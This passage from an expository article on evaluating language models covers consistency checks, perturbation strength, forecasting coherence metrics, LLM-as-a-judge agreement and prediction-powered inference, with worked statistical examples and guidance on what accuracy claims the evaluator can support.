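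The right amount of change is harder to define here than for capital cities. Good advice about a drought overlaps with good advice about a heat wave, so the answers should be somewhat similar, but the framework has no standard for how similar. An answer can also change for poor reasons. A model might give the same advice and only replace "San Diego" with "Miami". A changed question also retrieves different abstracts, so a model that merely summarises them will produce a different answer. The test therefore evaluates the search program and the model together.

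### Weak changes and strong ones

Whether an answer should change depends on how much the edit matters to the question. Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026) rate this from 0 to 3 in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*. An edit rated 0, such as a paraphrase, doesn't affect the reasoning, while one rated 3 clearly shifts support from one answer option to another. By "self-consistency" they mean that a model's answers fit the reasoning it writes out, not that repeated samples agree. They edit either the question or one step of the reasoning. For a question about wearing sandals in snow, one edited step describes snow as warm.

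An edit can change the meaning a lot without being strong in this sense. For example, describing bacon as a vegetable matters only when the answer depends on what bacon is. Distances between embeddings had almost no correlation with a human annotator's strength ratings (−0.06 for edited reasoning and −0.10 for edited questions). Ratings by Gemini 3 Flash, which was given the question and the reasoning, correlated with the annotator's at 0.89 for both kinds of edit.

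Le and colleagues compute the flip rate separately at each strength. A low rate at strength 0 means the model is *robust*, and a high rate at strength 3 means it is *responsive*. Their overall score is the difference:

overall = FR(3) − FR(0)

Subtracting one rate of answer changes from the other removes the reward for trivial consistency. A model that never changes its answer scores 0 − 0 = 0. A model that guesses at random among four options changes its answer 75% of the time at every strength, so it also scores 0. However, a model with rates of 60% and 0% gets the same score as one with rates of 100% and 40%, so a reader needs both rates.

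The study tests four small, older models on four multiple-choice datasets with 230 questions each. On science questions from ARC-Challenge, Llama 3 8B changed its answer after 84% of the strong edits to the question. Its overall score was 68.5, so it also changed its answer after roughly 15% of the edits that shouldn't have mattered. For edits to the reasoning, the rates were 29% and about 4%. The model therefore looks responsive but somewhat unstable when the question is edited, and stable but unresponsive when the reasoning is edited. Le and colleagues recommend comparing models only under the same type of edit.

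They also rated the edited reasoning from an earlier study, which had treated every edit as one that should change the answer. More than half of those edits had a strength of 0 or 1, and for most models fewer than 10% had a strength of 3. In such a test, many models would get a worse score for correctly keeping their answer.

Even at strength 3, the flip rate is more lenient than it could be. A strong edit shifts support to a particular option, but any change of answer counts, including a change to an option that the edit doesn't support. The flip rates for strong edits to the reasoning are also based on few cases.

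### Forecasts before the outcome is known

A forecasting question has no answer key until the event happens or fails to happen. Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on such questions in 2023, with four checks. Two are negation and paraphrase. A third asks for a quantity in five different years from 2025 to 2040, such as the men's 100-metre world record, which can fall but not rise. The fourth is Bayes' rule:

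*p*(A given B) × *p*(B) = *p*(B given A) × *p*(A)

Both sides are the probability that A and B both happen, so they must be equal. The researchers scaled each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2. Here is how often that happened:

| Check | Cases | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Order over time | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
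| Bayes' rule | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Asking the identical question four times produced less than a fifth as many strong violations as paraphrasing did, so sampling noise isn't the main cause.

GPT-4 improved greatly on every check except Bayes' rule. Fluri and colleagues infer that more complex checks may keep exposing errors as models improve. That may be true, but the checks score violations differently. For negation, a violation is strong if the probabilities add up to more than 1.2 or less than 0.8. For Bayes' rule, the score is the square root of the difference between the two sides of the equation, so a difference of just over 0.04 counts as strong. The order check is lenient by comparison. If the forecasts for two neighbouring years are swapped and the rest are in order, the score is only 0.05, although the sequence is impossible.

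When the researchers told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and answer both together, strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but the other kinds of violation didn't fall. Paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3% and Bayes violations from 58.8% to 68.6%, though each rise amounts to about five cases and could be due to chance.

The same method works for decisions that people dispute. In another experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, based on real criminal records. The evaluators then made each record better or worse. For 78 suspects (5%), the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. Evaluators don't need to know who should get bail to see that these decisions are inconsistent. But a model that refused everyone bail would pass this test.

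### Do coherent forecasters turn out to be right?

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the list to ten checks and compared the results with what later happened. They treat a model's forecasts as betting prices. If a model gives two rival candidates a 60% chance each, someone can bet against both and profit whoever wins. Their *arbitrage metric* is the largest profit that such a trader can guarantee. For negation, with forecasts *a* for an event and *b* for its opposite, it is

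*V* = −2 log(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*))

Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 give a *V* of 0.01, which the researchers use as the threshold for a violation. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also have a sum that differs from 1 by 0.10, but their *V* is 0.057 because the metric gives more weight to gaps near certainty. All ten checks use the same unit, so their profits can be added.

Of the questions, 242 came from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and a language model wrote the other 1,000 from news articles. All were about events after the models' training data ended, and their outcomes were known by the time of the analysis. The measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

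In each of the last two columns, the first figure is for the forecasting sites and the second is for the news questions. The violation rates are for o1-mini, a 2024 reasoning model from OpenAI. A positive correlation means that forecasters with larger violations tended to have worse Brier scores. The third column shows the result of applying each rule to a forecaster that answers 50% to every question.

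| Check | Rule | Always 50% | Violations | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | *p*(A) + *p*(not A) = 1 | passes | 58%, 52% | 0.60, −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | same forecast for both wordings | passes | 56%, 53% | 0.57, 0.13 |
| Consequence | if A implies B, *p*(A) ≤ *p*(B) | passes | 27%, 18% | 0.51, 0.21 |
| AndOr | *p*(A) + *p*(B) = *p*(A or B) + *p*(A and B) | passes | 65%, 57% | 0.20, 0.02 |
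| And | *p*(A and B) is within the limits that *p*(A) and *p*(B) allow | passes | 24%, 23% | 0.68, 0.54 |
| Or | *p*(A or B) is within the limits that *p*(A) and *p*(B) allow | passes | 48%, 48% | 0.14, −0.24 |
| But | *p*(A or B) = *p*(A) + *p*(B and not A) | fails | 60%, 63% | 0.20, 0.63 |
| Cond | *p*(A) × *p*(B given A) = *p*(A and B) | fails | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 |
| CondCond | the same for three events | fails | 30%, 54% | 0.78, 0.75 |
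| ExpEvidence | *p*(A) = *p*(A given B) × *p*(B) + *p*(A given not B) × *p*(not B) | passes | 47%, 45% | 0.20, −0.11 |

These violation rates are much higher than GPT-4's in 2023, but they were measured with a stricter threshold. The two probabilities in a negation pair should sum to 1, and here the sum can be off by at most about 0.10 before the pair counts as a violation, compared with 0.20 in the earlier study.

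Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster can pass the negation, paraphrase and ExpEvidence checks by always saying 50%. By their formulas, this forecaster also passes four others. The three checks it fails have an average correlation with the Brier score of 0.67, compared with 0.22 for the seven it passes. A plausible reason is that a vague forecaster can do well on those seven without knowing anything, though the And check, which is one of them, doesn't fit this explanation because its average is 0.61.

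Over all ten checks, the arbitrage metric had a correlation with the Brier score of 0.62 on the site questions and 0.49 on the news questions. A second metric, which counts how many standard deviations the forecasts are from coherence, reached 0.85 and 0.66. But the models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test that doesn't involve forecasting, also correlated with the Brier score, at 0.55 and 0.38. Better models tend to be both more coherent and more accurate, and Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that this accounts for part of their result. The study also used few forecasters, built from eight models from 2024, and the correlations are across forecasters rather than individual forecasts.

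In one experiment, a program asked gpt-4o-mini logically related questions and replaced its forecasts with the nearest coherent ones. For example, if the model gave an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%, the corrected forecast for the event would be about 45%. The corrected forecasts violated the targeted checks less often, but they weren't reliably more accurate or better on other checks. The correction uses only the model's own forecasts, so if the event's true chance was 90%, moving from 50% to 45% would not help. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on such checks could learn to satisfy them without forecasting better.

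They also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028. An evaluator can already use them to score any model's coherence, but can't score its accuracy until the outcomes are known.

### Coherent answers can all be false

A model can pass these tests and still give wrong answers. Suppose a model is asked whether a certain event will happen by 2028, by 2030 and by 2035. There are eight possible sets of yes-or-no answers, and the order rule allows four of them: yes to all three, yes from 2030 on, yes only for 2035, or no to all three. Three of those four are wrong, but a model that gives any of them passes. Adding the negated questions doesn't help, because a model can answer them consistently with any of the four sets.

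Probability forecasts can also be consistent but wrong. A forecaster could work from a detailed but fictional history of the next ten years, giving 100% to everything in it and 0% to everything else. It could pass all ten of the forecasting checks, because events in a coherent story obey the same logic as real ones. If every forecast turned out wrong, its Brier score would be 1, the worst possible.

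Fluri and colleagues likewise say of their own checks that "finding nothing does not mean an absence of bugs". Such tests are especially likely to miss an error when the model's answers to related questions are consistent with it. A model that has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia may say yes when asked whether Sydney is the capital, no when asked whether that is false, and no when asked whether Canberra is the capital. It may also pass the changed-subject test by correctly naming Wellington as the capital of New Zealand.

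## Choosing a metric when labels are complete, few or absent

The right metric depends mainly on how many of the correct answers the evaluator knows. With a full answer key, the evaluator can measure reliability directly, and a few hundred labels are enough to estimate it. Without labels, the evaluator can measure stability but not accuracy.

### A complete answer key

When every question has a labeled answer, average accuracy and worst-case accuracy are the first metrics to report. Average accuracy estimates how often users get a correct answer if they phrase questions roughly as the test does. Worst-case accuracy depends on how many wordings of each question the evaluator tests, so a report has to include the number of wordings.

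Consistency is still worth computing because it separates two kinds of failure. In the five-question example, the model gets at least one wording wrong on 80% of the questions. Its answers vary on 60% of the questions, and it repeats the same wrong answer on 20%. A vote over several wordings would fix Q2 and Q3 but not Q4, which needs a better model or a source document in the prompt.

The margin of error depends mostly on the number of questions. A test with 400 questions in six wordings each produces 2,400 answers, but answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. For real models with an average accuracy of 85%, the 95% margin falls between 1.4 points, which assumes all 2,400 answers are independent, and 3.5 points, which assumes the six answers to each question are always all right or all wrong. A worst-case accuracy of 85% has a margin of 3.5 points because each question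 counts once.

### No labels at all

*Bring Your Own Data! Self-Supervised Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) made an early case for testing without labels. Its method changes the input text and measures how much the model's output changes. As the abstract notes, this works on text from a live system, which has no answer key. Where similar labelled benchmarks existed, the results correlated strongly with them. The paper presents the method as a complement to labelled tests, which seems right, since an evaluator can't determine a model's accuracy from a score that only correlates with it, even strongly.

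The simplest use of consistency is to find unstable questions. An evaluator sorts the questions by plurality share and reads those with the lowest values. Disagreement among a question's answers indicates a wrong answer, a faulty variant or a matching error.

Consistency can also help compare two versions of a prompt, provided that both are tested on the same questions in the same wordings. Suppose the old prompt gets unanimous answers on 450 of 500 questions and the new one on 465. The net gain of 15 could come from 30 questions that became unanimous and 15 that stopped being so. If the prompts were equally stable, chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time. The same net gain could also come from 45 questions that became unanimous and 30 that stopped, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 10% of the time. The evaluator should therefore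 count the changes in each direction. It's also sensible to add some questions whose answers should change with the wording, because a prompt that makes the model answer "yes" to everything would otherwise get a perfect consistency score.

A working product can send low-scoring answers to a person for checking, and the threshold can depend on how many answers the staff have time to check. The evaluator can't describe the remaining answers as verified, since 60% of the errors in the financial study passed the consistency filter.

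Finally, an evaluator can track consistency over time to notice when a deployed system changes, since companies that host models sometimes update them without notice (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026, *Reliability without Validity*). A fixed set of questions works best, because results from fresh samples of users' questions vary even when the system stays the same. With 500 fresh questions a week and a true unanimity rate of 90%, the measured rate will often be two percentage points too high or too low.

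A change in consistency doesn't show whether the system got better or worse. If the model in the five-question example started answering B to every wording of Q2 and Q3, its unanimity rate would rise from 0.40 to 0.80, but its average accuracy would fall from 0.50 to 0.23.

### The model's own answers as the key

An evaluator without a key may be tempted to make one from the model's answers, as Cho and Watson's system allows. If the evaluator recognises the right answer, this is ordinary labelling. If the evaluator just picks the largest group, the supervised metrics turn into unsupervised ones under other names:

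| Accuracy | True key | Plurality answers as key |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40 | 0.60 or 0.80 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Worst-case | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Best-case | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Plurality | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Average accuracy becomes the mean plurality share, and worst-case accuracy becomes the unanimity rate. Plurality and best-case accuracy are perfect whatever the model answers. Original accuracy depends on how the evaluator breaks the tie between B and C on Q5. Only original accuracy can be lower than its true value, so the error almost always overstates the model's performance.

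Scoring a model against its own plurality answers can greatly overstate its accuracy. In Cho and Watson's results for SQuADv2 without the passages, gpt-3.5-turbo had an average accuracy of 22.9% on the validation questions. The mean plurality share can't be lower than M2, which was 86.3, so this method would have given the model an accuracy of at least 86%.

### Another model as the judge

A more common substitute for an answer key is a second language model that marks the answers, often called *LLM-as-a-judge*. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works when the judge has no correct answer for comparison. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, spending about an hour on each question, including checks. The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, had six models answer all 200, and asked human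 experts to mark the 1,200 responses.

Five of the six models then served as judges. Because these models had also answered the questions, the researchers could separate the questions each judge could answer from those it couldn't. The table shows the judges' agreement with the experts as *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for chance as Fleiss's kappa does but compares only two raters. A reference is an answer given to the judge alongside the one it is marking.

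| Judge | Could answer: no reference | Could answer: expert reference | Couldn't answer: no reference | Couldn't answer: own answer as reference | Couldn't answer: expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
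| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, the judges were little better than chance on questions they couldn't answer. Each verdict was already a majority vote over five runs, so repeating the judgement doesn't solve the problem. These are older models, and a newer judge will answer more questions, but it will still be weakest on the ones it gets wrong, and strong models often get the same questions wrong. The judges were also more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had written it themselves. A model that gives the same wrong answer to every wording of a question may well approve that answer as a judge.

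An expert reference raised agreement for every judge. A model can write the reference, as long as someone checks it. On the questions that GPT-4o answered correctly, the judges' overall kappa was 0.46 without a reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's verified answers and 0.69 with the experts' answers. Deliberately wrong references lowered it to 0.21. Unchecked references are risky. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed the GPT-4 reference answers that MT-Bench supplies for its 40 maths and reasoning questions and found 15 wrong or badly reasoned.

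Norman and colleagues studied a much larger group of 21 judges, including several released in 2026, and collected about 541,000 judgements. The judges chose the better of two responses. On MT-Bench, they matched the human choice 79–85% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.38–0.51, which is 34 to 41 points lower.

Chance agreement can't fully explain the gap between percentage agreement and kappa on MT-Bench, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. If the three labels (first response, second response, tie) are equally common, as the paper assumes, chance agreement is one third, and 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.78. The gap more likely arises because the percentage leaves out comparisons that humans called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. On RewardBench, where one response is always labelled better, the gap averages only 10 points. Reporting kappa is still good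 advice.

Their results on repeatability are more troubling for anyone who wants to validate a judge without labels, because they show that a judge, like the model it marks, can be consistently wrong. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, the highest in the study, so it gave almost the same verdicts every time. But when it judged each pair of responses in both orders, the share of verdicts for the first position was 19 percentage points away from the 50% expected of an unbiased judge. On JudgeBench, whose labels record which response is objectively correct, its kappa was only 0.29.

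A judge can also do well on one benchmark and poorly on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues recommend that anyone deploying a judge report kappa, test both orders, repeat the test at least three times, and use at least two benchmarks, one about preferences and one about correctness. If the judge's test-retest reliability exceeds 0.95, they advise checking that its position bias is below 0.10 before calling it reliable. They turned off reasoning mode in the models that have one, so those judges might do better or worse with it on.

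Even an accurate judge can rank models in the wrong order. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove this in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* for judges that are weaker than the models they evaluate. For example, a judge might get 80 of 100 yes/no questions right, while Model X gets the same 80 and five more right, and Model Y gets the same 80 and 15 more. The true scores are then 85 for X and 95 for Y. Scored against the judge's answers, however, X gets 95 because it shares 15 of the judge's mistakes, and Y gets 85 because it shares only five.

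They also show that a judge that agrees with the true marks 90% of the time can overstate or understate a model's accuracy by up to 10 points. The judge could therefore rank two models in the wrong order even when their true accuracies differ by almost 20 points.

An evaluator can correct a judge's score by taking its error rates into account. If the judge accepts 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and it accepts 86.75% of a model's answers overall, the model's accuracy is

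(0.8675 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) = 0.85

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds such error rates into a statistical model of the evaluation. According to the paper, most existing systems either treat the judge's verdicts as true or apply rough corrections, such as combining several prompts. The dependable source for the error rates is a sample of answers that people have marked.

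### A small labelled sample

An evaluator who can label only a few hundred questions and wants to measure worst-case accuracy should label those the model answers the same way under every wording. If the answers to a question conflict, at least one must be wrong, so the question fails without needing a label. When the answers agree, one label shows whether they are all right or all wrong.

Suppose a company has 10,000 questions without a key and asks its model each one in six wordings. The model gives a unanimous answer on 9,000 of them, a unanimity rate of 0.90. Experts mark a random sample of 200 unanimous answers and find 12 wrong, or 6%. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 3.5–10.2%. Worst-case accuracy is the unanimity rate times the share of unanimous answers that are right:

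0.90 × (1 − 0.06) ≈ 0.85

The same calculation with the ends of the interval gives a range of 0.81 to 0.87. The rate of consistent errors is 0.90 × 0.06, or about 5% of all questions.

This method is much more efficient than sampling from all the questions. If the experts had marked 200 random questions without knowing which were unanimous, the margin of error would have been about 70% wider, and they would have needed roughly 570 labels to match this method's precision.

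The sample doesn't measure how often the model is right on the 1,000 split questions, so it gives only a range for average accuracy. If the model got none of those answers right, average accuracy would be about 0.85. At most five of the six answers to a split question can be right, so average accuracy can't be higher than about 0.93, apart from sampling error. To narrow the range, the experts can also find the right answer to a few dozen split questions. A rough estimate of accuracy on these questions is enough, because they make up only a tenth of the total.

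The number of labels limits how strong a claim can be. If the experts had found no errors among the 200 answers, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5% (at 95% confidence). To claim an error rate below 1%, they would need about 300 answers with no errors.

The calculation also depends on a few conditions:

- The sample has to be random. Answers that are easy to check are probably also easier for the model to get right.
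- The variants and the answer matching have to be sound, or some of the "failed" questions will be faults in the test.
- The estimate holds for one model, one prompt and one kind of question. After an update, the evaluator needs new labels.

Human labels contain errors too. In the study by Krumdick and colleagues, all three annotators gave the same definite verdict on only 54% of the responses. The researchers discarded 14% of the responses because the annotators reached no consensus or mostly chose "not sure". The questions were supposed to have unambiguous answers, so an evaluator with harder material should have at least some of the answers marked twice.

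### Joining few labels to many unlabelled answers

The general method for combining a few labels with many automatic marks is *prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced for scientific data. An automatic marker scores a large set of answers. People mark a small random sample, which the automatic marker also scores, and the difference between their marks corrects the large-scale result:

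estimate = mean automatic mark on the large set + mean of (true mark − automatic mark) on the sample

Say a judge model marks 10,000 answers and accepts 92% of them. Experts and the judge both mark another 200 random answers, with these results:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Experts accept | 168 | 4 |
| Experts reject | 18 | 10 |

The judge accepts 93% of the sample and the experts 86%, so the judge overestimates accuracy by 7 points. Subtracting 7 points from 92% gives an estimated accuracy of 85%.

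The method makes no assumption about how good the judge is, so a bad judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. However, *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the automatic marks must not depend on the labelled data used for the correction. If an evaluator adjusts the judge's instructions until it does well on the 200 labelled answers, the judge will be more accurate on those than on the other 10,000, and the correction will be too small.

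The gain in precision is often modest. In this example, the 200 labels alone would give 86% with a margin of 4.8 points, and the combined estimate has a margin of 4.5. With a poor enough judge, the combined estimate would have a wider margin than the labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by taking a weighted average of the two estimates, with weights chosen from the data. Here the weights are about 0.6 for the combined estimate and 0.4 for the labels alone, and the margin falls to 4.3 points. Without the 10,000 automatic marks, reaching that margin would take about 250 labels.

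Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on such gains. With right-or-wrong marks, an unbiased estimate can multiply the value of the labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the true ones. If the judge agrees with the true marks no more often than the evaluated model is right, ρ² can't exceed one half, so the judge can at best double the value of the labels. In their experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, the factor stayed below two except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The limit doesn't apply when marking an answer is much easier than producing it, but that is rarely true of short factual questions.

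Consistency can replace the judge in this method, but how much it helps depends greatly on which accuracy the evaluator wants to estimate. In the company's example, "unanimous" has a correlation of about 0.78 with "right in every wording", because a question with differing answers cannot be right in every wording. By the formula, 200 labels then give as precise an estimate as about 510 labels would alone. Sampling only the unanimous answers does slightly better, since no labels are spent on questions that have already failed.

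Consistency helps much less in estimating the accuracy of single answers. In Zhang and colleagues' published counts for financial questions, the correlation between a consistency score of at least 0.8 and a correct answer is 0.30. At that correlation, 200 labels combined with consistency scores would be about as informative as 220 labels without them. That gain hardly justifies asking every question four times for this purpose alone.

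### What to report

The table uses the figures from the examples above, with six wordings per question.

| Situation | What to compute | What the evaluator may claim |
|---|---|---|
| Full key | Average and worst-case accuracy, with the unanimity rate beside them | "The model answers 85% of these questions correctly in all six wordings." |
| Labels for a random sample of unanimous answers | Unanimity rate × share of the sample that is right, with an interval | "Worst-case accuracy is about 85% (81–87%)." |
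| Labels for a random sample of all answers, plus a judge | Prediction-powered estimate, with a margin | "Accuracy is about 85%, give or take 4 points." |
| A judge but no labels | Share of answers that the judge accepts | "The judge accepted 92% of the answers." |
| No labels, one system | Unanimity rate or pairwise agreement | "The model gives the same answer in all six wordings on 90% of the questions." |
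| No labels, two prompts | Questions that became unanimous and questions that stopped being so | "The new prompt gives more stable answers." |
| No labels, over time | Unanimity rate on a fixed set of questions | "The system's behaviour has changed since last month." |

Zhang and colleagues propose three further rates for evaluators who use consistency to decide which answers to accept as trustworthy. The *certified-set error rate* is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The *CBI-within-inaccurate rate* (CBI stands for "consistent but inaccurate") is the share of all wrong answers that are accepted. The *answer-collapse rate* is the share of accepted wrong answers for which the model gave the identical answer to every variant.

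For the company that accepts only unanimous answers, the certified-set error rate is 6%. The CBI-within-inaccurate rate also requires labels for rejected answers. If experts found that 40% of the plurality answers on the split questions were wrong, the filter would have accepted about 540 wrong answers and rejected 400, letting through 57% of the errors. The answer-collapse rate is 100% by definition when the filter requires unanimity, so it's informative only for a looser filter.

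Zhang and colleagues want all three figures broken down by the kind of rewording. This is reasonable with a complete answer key, but 200 labels spread over ten kinds leave only 20 for each, so a 6% error rate would produce about one error per kind. With so few labels, an overall rate with its confidence interval is more useful than ten separate rates.
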